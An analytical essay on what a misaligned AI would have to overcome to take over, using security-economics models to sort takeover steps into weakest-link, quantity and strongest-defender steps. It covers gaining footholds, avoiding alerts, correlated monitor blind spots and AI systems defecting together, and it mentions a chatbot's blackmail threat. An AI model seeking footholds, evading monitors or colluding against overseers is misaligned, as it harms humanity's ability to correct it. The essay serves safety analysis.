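# Weakest links and strongest defenders: what a misaligned AI would have to beat to take over

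## What a takeover requires and whose defences count

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which one or more AI systems gain control over humanity's future and humans cannot take it back. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised this worry in the early decades of computing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a consensus review of research on general-purpose AI, describes continuing disagreement among experts. Some think outcomes as bad as human extinction are plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

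A takeover would require several steps, and most of them would set the AI against somebody, such as a firm whose computers it breaks into, a bank, a rival AI system or an army. Some of these defend themselves far better than others, so how capable an AI must be to take over depends on whose defences it has to beat.

### Takeover and misalignment

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales describes takeover as AI systems actively seizing power and disempowering humanity in the process. He distinguishes three kinds of disempowerment. Domination means AI systems hold illegitimate power over people and can make them act as they otherwise wouldn't. Incapacitation means people lose the ability to feed themselves, form relationships and build decent lives. Disenfranchisement means humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. These need not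 occur together. An AI that grew rich and hired people, for example, might hold a lot of power over them without spoiling their daily lives. If humanity loses control of the future for good, it is permanently disenfranchised, whether or not it is also dominated or incapacitated.

An AI has taken over only if humans cannot reverse the outcome, so it has to deal with everyone able to undo it. Suppose an AI seized the government of a small country and the neighbouring states threw it out a month later. That would be a disaster but not a takeover, because the AI beat one set of defenders and lost to another. Policy documents tend to speak of "loss of control", and Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found that published definitions of that term disagree on whether the loss must be irreversible. The definition in the European Union's Code of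 Practice for general-purpose AI doesn't necessarily imply that the loss is permanent, while the *International AI Safety Report* restricts the term to cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

A misaligned AI system pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, though definitions vary. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes one from the takeover debate, which counts a system as misaligned if it optimises for undesirable effects in the real world. The *International AI Safety Report* uses a wider definition that covers any tendency to behave against people's intentions. Its examples include a chatbot that threatened to blackmail a user, which nobody intended, but that chatbot could not have taken over anything. Misalignment can also arise by accident. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that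 always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

According to Bales, the usual argument that a misaligned AI would seek control of the world is that some systems will choose actions because they promote a goal, and that money, resources and freedom from interference help with nearly any goal. He is not fully persuaded, and guesses that AI won't seek power insatiably. He adds that the argument relies on the goals being large and long-lasting. Controlling civilisation would do little for a system whose whole aim is to give advice on one share purchase within the next minute, but it might help a system that wants to make as much money as possible, for ever. Whether AI systems will end up with goals of that size is, in his view, an open empirical question. The question of whose defences an AI must beat arises only if at least some of them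 do.

### Targets, defence levels and thresholds

A target is any person, firm, state or system that an AI would have to deceive, breach, buy from or overpower to complete a step of a takeover. Its defence level is the capability an attacker needs to beat it at stated odds. The definition includes the odds because how good they must be depends on what happens after a failed attempt. Poor odds are enough against a target that can't retaliate, since the attacker can keep trying or move on to another target. But if a failed attempt would lead a state to find the AI and switch it off, the attacker needs good odds on the first try.

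Steps differ in how many targets they involve and which ones. Someone caught in the rain who wants a dry place to sleep needs one unlocked shed, and it makes no difference how good the padlocks are on the rest of the sheds in the village. That is a weakest-link step: it succeeds if any one target, however poorly defended, is beaten. Someone trying to borrow £1,000 from friends needs enough of them to say yes, which makes it a quantity step. And someone who wants to keep a loud party going until dawn has to reckon with the neighbour who is readiest to call the police. This is a strongest-defender step, which fails unless the best-defended relevant party is beaten, won over or kept from acting. (The host doesn't have to win an argument with the neighbour. The neighbour might be away, or might have come to the party.)

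A capability threshold is a stated level of AI ability at which a developer or regulator requires extra safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all adopted frameworks based on such thresholds, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes. Regulators have used the amount of computation used in training as a stand-in for ability. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and US Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold at 10<sup>26</sup>. The companies' thresholds differ substantially, and Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) argue in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that this makes it hard for outsiders to compare them or to check whether a model has crossed one. Defences also vary, so a threshold such as "able to breach computer networks" describes very different abilities depending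 on whose networks are meant.

### The parts of a takeover

According to the *International AI Safety Report*, a system would need to evade oversight, carry out long plans and prevent other actors from taking countermeasures, combining these abilities in sequence over a long period in the real world. Experts disagree about what level of each ability would be enough. These requirements can be restated as what the AI must obtain, including a foothold, and whom it must get past. A foothold is access to a system outside the AI's authorised environment that lets the AI keep operating.

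| Step | Likeliest kind | Why the sorting is open to dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Getting a foothold | Weakest-link | Any neglected computer gives access, but few neglected computers can run a large model, and the AI may have to get past its own developer first. |
| Raising money | Quantity | Small frauds and ordinary paid work add up, but large sums attract banks' fraud teams and the police. |
| Getting computing power | Quantity | An AI could rent or hijack many small machines, but much of the best hardware sits in large, guarded data centres. |
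| Recruiting human helpers | Weakest-link | One gullible or greedy person is easy to find, but people with access to dangerous facilities have usually passed some vetting. |
| Staying in operation | Weakest-link | One overlooked copy is enough to survive, but the world's best investigators can join the search for it. |
| Overcoming rival AI systems | Strongest-defender | The most capable rival could stop the attempt, or it could join in. |
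| Stopping armed states from reversing the outcome | Strongest-defender | The best-armed state must fail to act, but its forces depend on suppliers, software and officers who may be easier targets. |

Not every route to a takeover needs every step. In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, the researcher Paul Christiano describes what he considers the most likely path to catastrophe. He imagines a world where, before anything has gone wrong, AI systems already run factories and data centres, write most code, make most trades and would do the fighting in a war. A misaligned AI in that world wouldn't need to steal computing power, because people would already have handed it over. Most of the early steps would be unnecessary, and a takeover would depend on whether the remaining defenders, many of them also AI systems, resisted.

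### Two ways to set the bar

One view of takeover starts from the attacker's ability to choose its target, which means defenders have to cover every opening. An AI that wants somewhere to run can skip the bank and look for a machine that nobody has updated in years. If it needs a person's help, it can approach a lonely engineer instead of a suspicious general. The law also requires defenders, and any AI systems working for them, to respect property and borders, which the attacker doesn't have to do. If one gap is enough to start something nobody can stop, everyone is only as safe as the worst-defended party. On this view, better security at the hundred most careful organisations achieves rather little.

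The strongest-defender framing starts instead from what it means to have control. An AI that controls humanity's future has to keep that control against everyone who could undo it, including nuclear-armed states and the laboratories with the most capable AI. Breaking into a school's computers does not weaken them. Bales argues that if an AI used force, people would probably retaliate, perhaps by trying to shut it down, and would use whatever AI systems they still controlled. Even weaker systems might reduce the attacker's advantage. Where several powerful AI systems compete, people could ally with some against others. An AI facing those risks might do better to trade with humans than to fight them.

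Christiano similarly argues that, in the world he describes, one AI system behaving badly is generally not a problem, since plenty of others would oppose it, flag it, or let humans correct it. Takeover requires many systems to fail together, which he compares to a revolt or a coup. Each system holds back while it expects the others to crush it, and joins once it expects them to join. A war could cause that shift. Strong defenders are therefore less reassuring if they are mostly AI systems with the same flaw, because they may change sides instead of fighting the attacker.

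An audience member asked Christiano whether a takeover could begin in a single country, such as North Korea. He thought local failures were possible, though he would be surprised to see a whole country fall, and he thought the meaning of such an event would be obvious to everyone. He was more worried about what AI systems might learn from the response to small failures. If developers train their systems not to repeat each one, the systems may learn to behave, or they may learn that misbehaviour only works when it is too big to correct. An early success against a weak target might therefore warn the strong ones, but training in response to it might also remove later warnings.

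Much of the dispute between the two framings is about whether an AI could use what it gains from weak targets to beat strong ones. Money buys computing power, which runs more copies of the AI, which earn more money. If a foothold could grow this way for a year unnoticed, the strongest defenders might never get to use their advantage, and the single-gap framing would be roughly right. If growth makes the AI conspicuous long before it can match a major state, the strongest-defender framing is closer. People who accept nearly everything else in a takeover story can still disagree about this. One example is the online discussion *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, about a well-known takeover scenario. In it, Abram Demski reads Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, as accepting the scenario's whole timeline for the sake of argument, up to its last steps. On this reading, Buterin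 doubts that biotechnology, hacking and persuasion would let a superintelligent AI complete the takeover.

### Fixed targets, moving targets and averages

An absolute requirement is the ability needed against a fixed target. A relative requirement is the ability needed against defenders who are also improving, partly through AI. The difference is easy to see with invented numbers. Say an AI scores 40 on some scale of hacking ability and gains 10 points a year, and a target's defence level is 70. If the target never changes, the AI catches up in three years. If the target improves by 4 points a year, the gap of 30 closes at only 6 points a year, and catching up takes five. If the target improves by 10, the AI never catches up. In general, with starting ability *A*, starting defence level *D*, and yearly gains *a* and *d*, the time is

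$$t = \frac{D - A}{a - d}$$

provided *a* is larger than *d*.

Neglected targets have a *d* near zero almost by definition, so the capability an AI needs to beat them is close to absolute, and general progress in AI will reach it sooner or later. The best-defended parties tend to have early access to the best AI and the staff to use it, so the capability needed to beat them is mostly relative to their own. If a model can carry out an attack that last year's models couldn't, that is therefore decent evidence that weak targets are vulnerable, but much poorer evidence that strong ones are. Defenders who improve by handing their defence to AI systems also come to depend on those systems being trustworthy, which is Christiano's worry again.

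An average level of defence obscures all of this. Take three towns of ten firms each, with an average defence level of 50 in every town. In the first town all ten firms sit at 50. In the second, nine sit at 55 and one at 5. In the third, nine sit at 40 and one at 140. An attacker with an ability of 45 gets nowhere in the first town, finds its one foothold in the second, and beats nine firms out of ten in the third while having no hope against the last. Raise the attacker's ability to 60 and it beats everybody in the first two towns but is still stuck on the same firm in the third. The single-gap framing needs the figure for the worst-defended firm and the strongest-defender framing needs the figure for the best. Quantity steps need to know how much money or computing power lies below the attacker's level. (Economists have formal versions of all three, built on a minimum, a maximum and a sum.)

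### Kinds of evidence

Nobody has observed a takeover, so all the evidence is indirect. Formal models, mostly from economics, show what follows if a contest has a certain structure, but they can't show that a takeover would have that structure. Scenario studies trace a possible path to takeover step by step. Parts of that path can be checked against known facts, such as what computing power costs, but the studies rely on their writers' judgement about how AI systems and governments would behave. Controlled experiments measure real AI systems, but only in settings that researchers have built. Records of breaches involve real targets and defenders, but most of the attackers have been people who wanted money, and the records leave out intrusions that nobody noticed.

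*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic review of the experiments. It covers 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, including deception, persuasion and self-preservation. The review assessed whether each study measured what it claimed to measure, covered the whole ability, and carried over to the real world. Its overall verdict was "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the evidence, not a probability. No study scored high on carrying over to the real world. The review included two studies of autonomous replication, an AI's ability to copy itself onto new machines and keep running, and they pointed in opposite directions. That ability bears directly on whether an AI could gain footholds and stay in operation.

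Some of these weaknesses will shrink with better experiments and newer models, since the review covers only systems available up to mid-2025. Others may not, because responsible researchers can't release an AI to find out whether it would escape, so realistic tests of the most dangerous abilities may never exist. Uuk and colleagues also rated each property separately and did not model how they work together, although a takeover would need several in sequence. Incident reports from deployed systems could supply some of the missing evidence, but Uuk and colleagues warn that in the most severe cases people might not detect the incident or might be unable to recover from it.

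## What economic models say about the weakest and strongest defender

Economists compared weak and strong contributors to a common defence long before the debate about AI takeover, as part of the theory of public goods. A public good is something like a flood barrier, which protects everyone behind it whether or not they helped pay for it. Economists had usually assumed that a community gets the sum of its members' contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that two other rules matter in practice. Under the weakest-link rule, the community gets only the smallest contribution, as when each member looks after one link of a chain. Under the best-shot rule, it gets the largest, as when many people seek one overwhelmingly important prize and anyone's success would secure it for all.

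These rules describe how people's defences combine at each step of a takeover. In a weakest-link step, humanity's protection equals the weakest defence anyone has. In a strongest-defender step it equals the strongest, and in a quantity step it is roughly the sum of everyone's defences.

### Who builds the wall

In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian applies the three rules to computer systems, whose reliability depends on many programmers and administrators. He illustrates them with a city under attack. If all the builders work on one wall and its overall strength matters, the city's safety depends on the sum of their efforts. If the wall varies in height and the enemy comes over at the lowest point, safety depends on the minimum effort. If the city has several walls, only the highest matters.

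Each builder in Varian's model gains something if the defence holds, pays for every unit of effort, and decides alone how much to do. Take a merchant to whom a standing wall is worth 10 and a farmer to whom it is worth 4, and let a unit of work cost either of them 1. Suppose also that *x* units of work give the wall a chance of 1 − e<sup>−*x*</sup> of holding. (The numbers and the formula are invented.) A builder who values the wall at *v* and pays *c* per unit keeps going until the next unit would cost more than it adds, which happens when the chance of holding reaches

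$$P = 1 - \frac{c}{v}$$

That is 90% for the merchant and 75% for the farmer.

If the sum counts, the merchant builds until the wall has a 90% chance of holding. The farmer would have stopped at 75%, so he free-rides, meaning that he builds nothing and still enjoys the protection. Varian finds that, in general, the person with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work, both in this case and when only the highest wall counts. If the lowest point counts, the farmer sets the level, because the merchant gains nothing by building his own stretch higher than the farmer's.

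| What counts | Who builds | Chance of holding if each decides alone | Chance of holding if they do what is best for both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of efforts | The merchant | 90% | 93% |
| Highest wall | The merchant | 90% | 93% |
| Lowest point | Both, as much as the farmer wants | 75% | 86% |

Without an agreement, 75% is also the best they can expect. If the farmer thought the merchant would build nothing, he would build nothing either, and neither could gain by building alone. Any level between nothing and 75% can persist for the same reason, since neither gains by changing his own level alone. Varian shows that they reach 75% if one builds first and the other can see it.

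In this example the weakest-link rule leaves the larger shortfall, 11 points against 3, but only because the two builders value the wall so differently. If the city instead had a thousand identical households, each valuing the wall at 10, they would still end up at 90% under the sum rule, although the wall would be worth 10,000 to the city and a planner would aim for 99.99%. Under the weakest-link rule the planner would also stop at 90%, since each extra unit of height takes a thousand units of work. Hirshleifer argued that communities undersupply a public good much less when the weakest link counts than under the sum rule, and more when the best shot counts. He thought this explained why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when everyone's survival may depend on each person doing their duty.

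Large numbers of people are therefore no obstacle to a weakest-link defence if they are all alike, but in practice they differ. Varian found that as more people join who differ in how hard they find it to take care, a system becomes more reliable under the sum rule and less reliable under the weakest-link rule. This is because a bigger group is more likely to include both someone who finds care very easy and someone who finds it very hard. On this reasoning, connecting more organisations to the same networks should make humanity's strongest defender stronger and its weakest defender weaker.

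The best-shot results are less reassuring about relying on the strongest defender than they may look, because the party doing the work counts only its own losses. That may not matter much for a large state, which has its whole future at stake. But a company can lose no more than it is worth, however much damage an AI it failed to stop does to others. Varian also notes that the party that cares most may end up doing the work even when another could do it more cheaply. For example, a government may care most about stopping a misaligned AI when a laboratory could build the means at a fraction of the cost.

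### A shared wall and a row of shops

People also use "weakest link" for a different situation, in which an attacker picks the easiest of many separate targets. Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008), in *Secure or Insure?*, call this the weakest-target game. If a burglar breaks into the shop with the worst lock on a street, the other shopkeepers lose nothing, whereas everyone in a city suffers when an enemy gets over the lowest point of its wall.

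Players in both games can spend money in two ways. Protection makes an attack less likely to succeed, and self-insurance, such as keeping backups, reduces the loss from a successful one. With a shared wall, everyone matches the lowest level of protection, as in Varian's model. Suppose a player with no protection expects to lose 10, full protection costs 2 and full insurance costs 4. Protecting is then worthwhile only if every player reaches at least 75% of full protection. Below that, it is cheaper to rely on backups alone. If each player has a 1% chance of giving up on protection, the chance that at least one does is 63% among 100 players and 99% among 500. Grossklags and colleagues conclude that the slightest rumour of a defection can bring down the whole defence. In a takeover, nobody could rely on backups, because humans can't reverse the loss.

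On the street of shops, the shopkeepers never settle on their locks. Each wants a lock slightly better than the worst one on the street, so whoever has the worst lock buys a better one, which leaves someone else with the worst. For almost all settings of the model, the shopkeepers spend more on protection than is good for them as a group. A planner would either have one shopkeeper insure the stock and leave the door unprotected while the rest spent almost nothing, or put up a decoy shop for the burglar to rob. *Defense against an opportunistic challenger* (2014) models a challenger who looks at two defenders and attacks the weaker. The defenders waste most of the value of what they are defending by trying to outdo each other, and they do better if they form an alliance.

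An AI looking for a foothold would pick the weakest target, as the burglar does, but the loss would be shared, as it is when a city wall is breached. This combination is worse than either game alone. The shopkeepers overspend on security because whoever is robbed bears the loss. If an AI quietly copied itself onto a neglected server, the owner might lose only a little electricity, and so would have paid very little to prevent it. Most of the danger would fall on people with no say in how the server was protected. *Weakest Target Security Games with Heterogeneous Agents* (2011) covers a similar case, in which one player with little to lose distorts the incentives of all the others and the group defends itself very badly. The planner's solution of sacrificing one shop doesn't help either, because it assumes that the burglar stops after robbing it.

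The benefit of improving the worst defences depends on how limited the attacker is. In the version of the street game described so far, the attacker always succeeds against the least-protected player, so someone has to lose. Grossklags and colleagues also analyse an attacker whose chance of success falls as the weakest player's protection rises. In that case, if protection costs no more than insurance, the only stable outcome is that everybody protects fully and nobody suffers a breach. Improving the worst defences could work in the same way against an AI of modest ability, provided somebody pays the owners of those systems to protect them.

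### One win against many

*Asymmetric Conflict* (Clark and Konrad, 2007) models an attacker and a defender who fight on several fronts. The attacker needs to win on only one, so the defender has to hold them all. Even if the defender has the advantage on every front, its payoff falls to zero when there are many fronts, and it may surrender without a fight. This is partly because the risk of losing at least one front grows with the number of fronts. A defender with a 99% chance of holding each front has an 82% chance of holding twenty and a 37% chance of holding a hundred. The defender also has less incentive to fight, because whatever it spends on one front is wasted if another falls.

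A single win gives an AI a foothold somewhere, but the contest describes a whole takeover only if that foothold can then grow unopposed. If the AI also has to defeat or neutralise every state that could reverse the outcome, it becomes the side that must win everywhere. By the logic of Clark and Konrad's model, being stronger than each opponent would then not be enough if there were many of them. Their number protects them only if they are separate fronts. An AI might defeat several at once if their armed forces all ran on the same software, or if their own AI systems changed sides together, as Christiano fears.

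Clark and Konrad's defender also has no chance to learn, though real defenders usually do. *The Iterated Weakest Link*, by Böhme and Moore, models a defender who protects an asset against several possible threats and can pay to block each one. The defender doesn't know which threat is cheapest for an attacker to carry out, but the attacker does. In each round, the attacker carries out the cheapest unblocked threat if it is profitable. The defender sees which threat was used and blocks it, and the attacker moves on to the next weakest point, until no attack is profitable.

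Suppose a shop holds £10,000 of stock and has twenty possible ways in, each costing £800 to secure. Securing all of them would cost £16,000, more than the stock is worth. Only three are easy enough to tempt a thief, but the owner can't tell which. If each burglary costs £1,000, the owner can wait for the three burglaries, secure the opening used each time, and prevent any more for a total of £5,400. Böhme and Moore use similar reasoning to argue that letting some attacks succeed can be rational.

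This is reassuring about AI only if the defender survives each breach and notices it. Break-ins by AI systems that are still fairly weak may well meet both conditions, and then it makes sense to study each one and repair the weakness it exposed. After a takeover, however, the defender has no later chance to repair its defenses, and it can't learn from a foothold that an AI keeps hidden. The shopkeeper's policy also leaves seventeen openings unsecured because no ordinary thief would bother with them, but an attacker who didn't care about the value of the stock could still use them.

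### Why most careless people go unharmed

Weakest-link models predict far more harm than people seem to suffer. If one weakness were enough for an attack to succeed, nearly all internet users should become victims each year. When Herley published *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* in 2010, only a small fraction of the nearly two billion users appeared to, although many neglected basic precautions.

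Florêncio and Herley (2011) argue in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* that an attacker who targets many people at once faces the sum of all defenders' efforts. A large-scale attack has to be profitable on average, not just in particular cases. In their example, knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

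Suppose one person in a hundred uses their dog's name as a password, finding out a name costs £5 in labour, and the thief makes £100 from each account that opens. A hundred attempts then cost £500 and bring in £100, so trying a million people would lose £4 million. Ten thousand of those people have passwords the thief could guess, but they are safe because the precautions of the other 990,000 make the attack unprofitable. Effort adds up in the sense that each careful person makes the attack slightly less profitable, and so protects the careless.

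Herley's later article, *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, sets out the costs in more detail. A criminal has to find a victim, break in, and turn the access into money, and the average gain over all attempts, including the failures, has to exceed the cost of all three steps. Some attacks are scalable, meaning that doubling the number of people attacked adds very little cost, as with junk email. These reach almost everyone, but they are so visible that they attract defenders and competing criminals. Most attacks take some effort for each victim, and for these the main difficulty is finding the right victims. If one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the criminal needs one attempt in 20 to pay, he needs signs that are 500 times as common among worthwhile victims as among everybody else. By comparison, after decades of research, a positive mammogram is about 14.5 times as common among women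 with breast cancer as among women without it.

Getting at the money is hard too, because banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud. Thieves therefore depend on "money mules", who accept the stolen money and send it on in a form that can't be reversed. Each mule can be used only once or twice, and Herley thinks the supply of mules limits password theft more than the supply of passwords does. He thinks most possessions escape theft because nobody has found them worth trying to steal. Gaynor argues in *The worst truism in information security* that defenders are winning as long as an undetected attack costs more than it would yield, whether or not their systems have flaws.

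In *The Weakest Link Fallacy*, Hoepman objects to the weakest-link idea for a reason unrelated to profit. He argues that nobody designs a secure system as a chain, just as engineers don't design a plane to crash when one engine fails. A burglar who breaks a window still has to deal with the alarm. If someone forges the smart cards in an electronic payment system, the records will show the same card in two distant places at once, and the operator can block it. Gaynor makes a related point that if defenders are watching for intruders, the attacker is the one who has to avoid every mistake.

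Hoepman's argument is surely right for a well-run system, whose defence level depends on all its layers together. But an attacker looking for the weakest target will avoid well-run systems, and a server its owner has forgotten has no alarm. The argument has more force when applied to the world as a whole, where losing one neglected machine to an AI is like losing a window, and the police, the large laboratories and the intelligence services are the alarm. This is the strongest-defender framing again, and Christiano's worry applies here too, because the alarms may all fail together.

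### Cheap labour

The argument from profit depends on each attempt costing the attacker something. Herley writes that if attacks cost nothing, this constraint disappears and the old rule that a defender can't neglect anything applies again. He calls cost the principal brake on attackers. Much of that cost is human time spent on research and conversation, which AI labour could make cheap.

In the example of the dog's name, the attack breaks even if finding out a name costs £1. At 50p, the scheme that lost £4 million earns £500,000. Cheaper attempts also make it easier to choose victims. If each attempt cost a hundredth as much, the criminal who needed one attempt in 20 to pay off would need only one in 2,000. He could then rely on signs only five times as common among worthwhile victims as among other people, a much weaker test than a mammogram. At a five-hundredth of the cost, he could try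 everybody without looking for signs, so attacks that used to take effort for each victim would have become scalable.

AI can write to a million people, but a thief would still need money mules, and an attack on that many people would be as visible as ever. Defenders also get cheap labour from AI. A short model at the end of Varian's paper has one attacker and one defender, and the outcome depends on which side has the lower ratio of cost to benefit. If the defender's ratio is lower, the attacker gives up. If the attacker's is lower, the defender must make every effort just to limit the damage. Cutting both sides' costs by the same proportion doesn't change which ratio is lower. A bank can use AI to watch its accounts, so it may hold its position, but a forgotten server has nobody to defend it, however cheap labour becomes.

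There is little direct evidence on this yet. In *The Sutton effect*, Grossman reports that Ben Collier, Jack Hughes and Daniel Thomas found that "vibe coding", in which people have AI write their software, had not made much difference to the business of cybercrime in its early days. She adds that the lower levels of that business were already heavily automated. This is a second-hand account of early findings about human criminals, and it concerns the cost of writing code, whereas Herley thought the decisive costs were those of finding victims and getting money out. It is a reason to doubt that cheap AI labour has already overturned the argument from profit, but much weaker evidence about whether it will.

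### Access without profit

Herley limits his argument to attackers who want money. He notes that an attacker who only wants access has often finished once he gets in. An AI seeking a foothold would be closer to the second kind, because it wouldn't have to sell anything or find a money mule, and it could stop after one success.

The dog's-name attack looks very different from this point of view. It is hopeless as a business, since each account costs £500 to open and yields £100. But 460 attempts, costing £2,300, give a 99% chance of opening at least one account, and an attacker who needs just one has no reason to care that the average attempt loses money. For a single foothold, then, the weakest-link analysis survives the objection even at the old price of labour, and cheap labour only lowers the bill. (The account has to be of some use, of course, and one machine may not be enough to run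 the AI.)

The objection applies again when the AI needs a large amount of something. To raise millions of pounds, it would need attacks that are profitable on average after accounting for money mules and failed attempts, as any criminal would. Gathering computing power from thousands of small machines is similar, although an AI with another source of income might be willing to lose money to get machines it wanted to use itself.

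Even if the AI needs only one foothold, its failed attempts risk exposing it. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of alerting somebody, 460 attempts have a 90% chance of raising at least one alert. A criminal abroad can often ignore an alert, and so could an AI if whoever received it took it for ordinary crime. But an alert that reached the AI's own developer could end the takeover attempt, so the weakest target is a good choice only if nobody capable is watching it.

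## How to compute the capability a chain of steps requires

The economic models describe one contest at a time. An AI attempting a takeover would have to win several, and it could approach some of them in more than one way. The capability it needs therefore depends on how the difficulties of the separate steps combine.

### Steps in a row and alternative routes

*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) introduced a diagram for this problem that security analysts still use. The attacker's goal goes at the top, and the ways of reaching it branch out below. AND joins steps the attacker must all complete, and OR joins alternatives. In Schneier's example, a thief can open a safe by cutting it open OR learning the combination, and one way to learn the combination is to get the owner to say it aloud AND be listening at the time.

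Anterola and colleagues use the same distinction to estimate the odds that an attack succeeds. If all the steps must succeed, the probabilities multiply:

$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_k$$

Each *p* is the chance of completing a step given that the attacker has completed all the earlier ones. With that definition the formula is exact even if the steps are related, for instance because a team that manages one step is probably skilled enough for the next. If a step has two independent routes, with chances *p* and *q*, the attacker fails only if both routes fail, so the chance of success is

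$$1 - (1 - p)(1 - q)$$

Suppose a chain has three steps with chances of success of 90%, 90% and 2%. The whole chain succeeds 1.6% of the time. Making the two easy steps certain raises that only to 2%, while raising the hard step's chance to 20% raises it to 16%. If the hard step instead has five independent routes, each with a 2% chance, the step succeeds 9.6% of the time and the chain 7.8%, almost five times the original figure. Anterola and colleagues warn about this effect in their model of biological attacks, where an attacker could complete two of the six stages in several ways. Giving each stage a single small probability will understate the risk.

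Multiplying estimates for many steps can also give badly wrong results. Anterola and colleagues multiplied expert estimates for eight phases of an intrusion into a company's network and got an 8.4% overall chance of success. But Anthropic's model Mythos Preview completed 6 out of 10 attempts on a cyber range, a simulated computer network used to test attack skills. Luck is unlikely to explain the gap, because a system with a true success rate of 8.4% would succeed six or more times in only about one in 18,000 sets of ten attempts. The expert estimates were for a different kind of intrusion, and a simulated network may be easier than a real one. Anterola and colleagues leave the discrepancy as an open question. Part of the problem is that small errors in each estimate compound when many are multiplied. Eight phases at 80% each give 17%, while eight at 90% give 43%, and few experts could reliably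 tell an 80% phase from a 90% one.

### Many weak targets

For an AI that wants a foothold, every possible target is another route. If it has the same chance *p* against each of *n* independent targets, its chance of beating at least one is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With a 2% chance of success per target, the chance of succeeding against at least one is 26% for 15 targets, 87% for 100 and 99% for 230. With a chance of one in a thousand per target, it takes about 4,600 targets to reach 99%.

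These figures assume that attempts are independent. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (Shaffer and Voicu, 2026), which estimates how likely attackers are to exploit the flaws in an organisation's software, gives an example where this assumption fails. If fifteen flaws each have an independent 2% chance of exploitation, there is a 26% chance that attackers exploit at least one. But if all fifteen are in the same component, it is more reasonable to treat them as one flaw with a 2% chance, so assuming independence overstates the risk about thirteen times.

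The same applies to organisations whose defences are alike. Suppose an AI has a 2% chance against each of 200 firms:

| How the firms' defences are related | Chance of beating at least one | Average number beaten | Chance of beating 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 98% | 4 | Practically zero |
| Twenty groups of ten, each group standing or falling together | 33% | 4 | Less than 0.01% |
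| All standing or falling together | 2% | 4 | 2% |

So shared defences make a foothold less likely but leave the average number of firms beaten unchanged, because occasionally the AI beats them all at once. This raises the risk at quantity steps, which may need dozens of targets, and raises it more where an AI must get past several strong defenders. If it has a 50% chance against each of ten independent defenders, it beats them all about once in a thousand attempts. If a single flaw would defeat all ten, it beats them all half the time.

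Real defences are probably somewhere in between, and AI may be making them more alike. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) says that organisations across the internet already share a lot of code and buy their protection from a handful of companies. It adds that they could become more alike still if a few AI systems write most software or run most defences, though instructing AI systems to vary their work might be enough to prevent this. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which Ron, Baudry and Monperrus had coding agents write 48 versions of the same program, many of which failed in the same places. It also reports that the errors of different models tend to coincide more as the models become more capable.

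AI monitors can also fail together. If three independent monitors each miss 10% of intrusions, all three miss the same one only 0.1% of the time. Three copies of one model may all miss the same 10%. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) proves that adding copies of a monitor does not remove a blind spot they share. Nobody seems to have measured how far the defences of the strongest states and laboratories would fail together, the figure that matters most for takeover.

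### From odds to capability

Probabilities show how likely a given AI is to succeed. To find out how capable an AI must be, it is easier to work with defence levels. The three kinds of step then follow three rules:

- A weakest-link step requires the lowest defence level among the available targets.
- A quantity step requires the lowest level at which the targets within reach add up to the total the AI needs.
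- A strongest-defender step requires the highest defence level among the parties that could stop it.

These are the attacker's side of the economists' minimum, sum and maximum.

A route requires the capability that its hardest step requires. Someone who has to get over a 2-metre wall and then a 4-metre wall needs a 4-metre ladder, and the lower wall adds nothing. If there are several routes, the attacker takes the easiest, so the capability required overall is

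$$R = \min_{\text{routes}} \; \max_{\text{steps}} \; R_{\text{step}}$$

*Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes (with Appendix)* (Copae, Soltani and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2025) lists the same rule for the least skill an attacker needs, the minimum over alternatives and the maximum over required steps. The money an attacker needs is instead the sum over required steps, because the attacker has to pay for each one.

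Hardening one route helps only up to the difficulty of the next easiest, because the attacker chooses the route. In one version of Schneier's safe, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. If the owner pays that person enough to raise the bribe to $80,000, the cheapest such attack becomes threatening the person, at $60,000.

The rule about the hardest step doesn't account for probabilities multiplying. If an AI has exactly the capability needed to complete each of three steps 90% of the time, it completes all three 73% of the time. To have a 90% chance overall, it needs about a 96.5% chance on each step. The rule therefore works well if a small gain in capability takes the AI from almost certain failure to almost certain success, and less well if its chances improve slowly. In a long chain where the AI gets only one attempt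 at each step, the capability needed could be noticeably higher than the hardest step alone requires.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. There are five groups of targets, and an AI that reaches a group's defence level can beat every target in it.

| Target | Defence level | Units of computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Small firms | 2 | 100 |
| Regional clouds | 4 | 300 |
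| Large clouds | 7 | 2,000 |
| Leading laboratories | 9 | 1,000 |
| Strongest state | 10 | 0 |

To take over, the AI has to gain a foothold anywhere, collect 350 units of computing power, and stop the strongest state from reversing the outcome. Gaining a foothold requires a capability of 2, since small firms are the easiest targets. Collecting the computing power requires 4, because an AI at 2 can get only 100 units, while an AI at 4 can get 400 from small firms and regional clouds together. Stopping the strongest state requires 10, so the whole takeover requires 10, the highest of the three.

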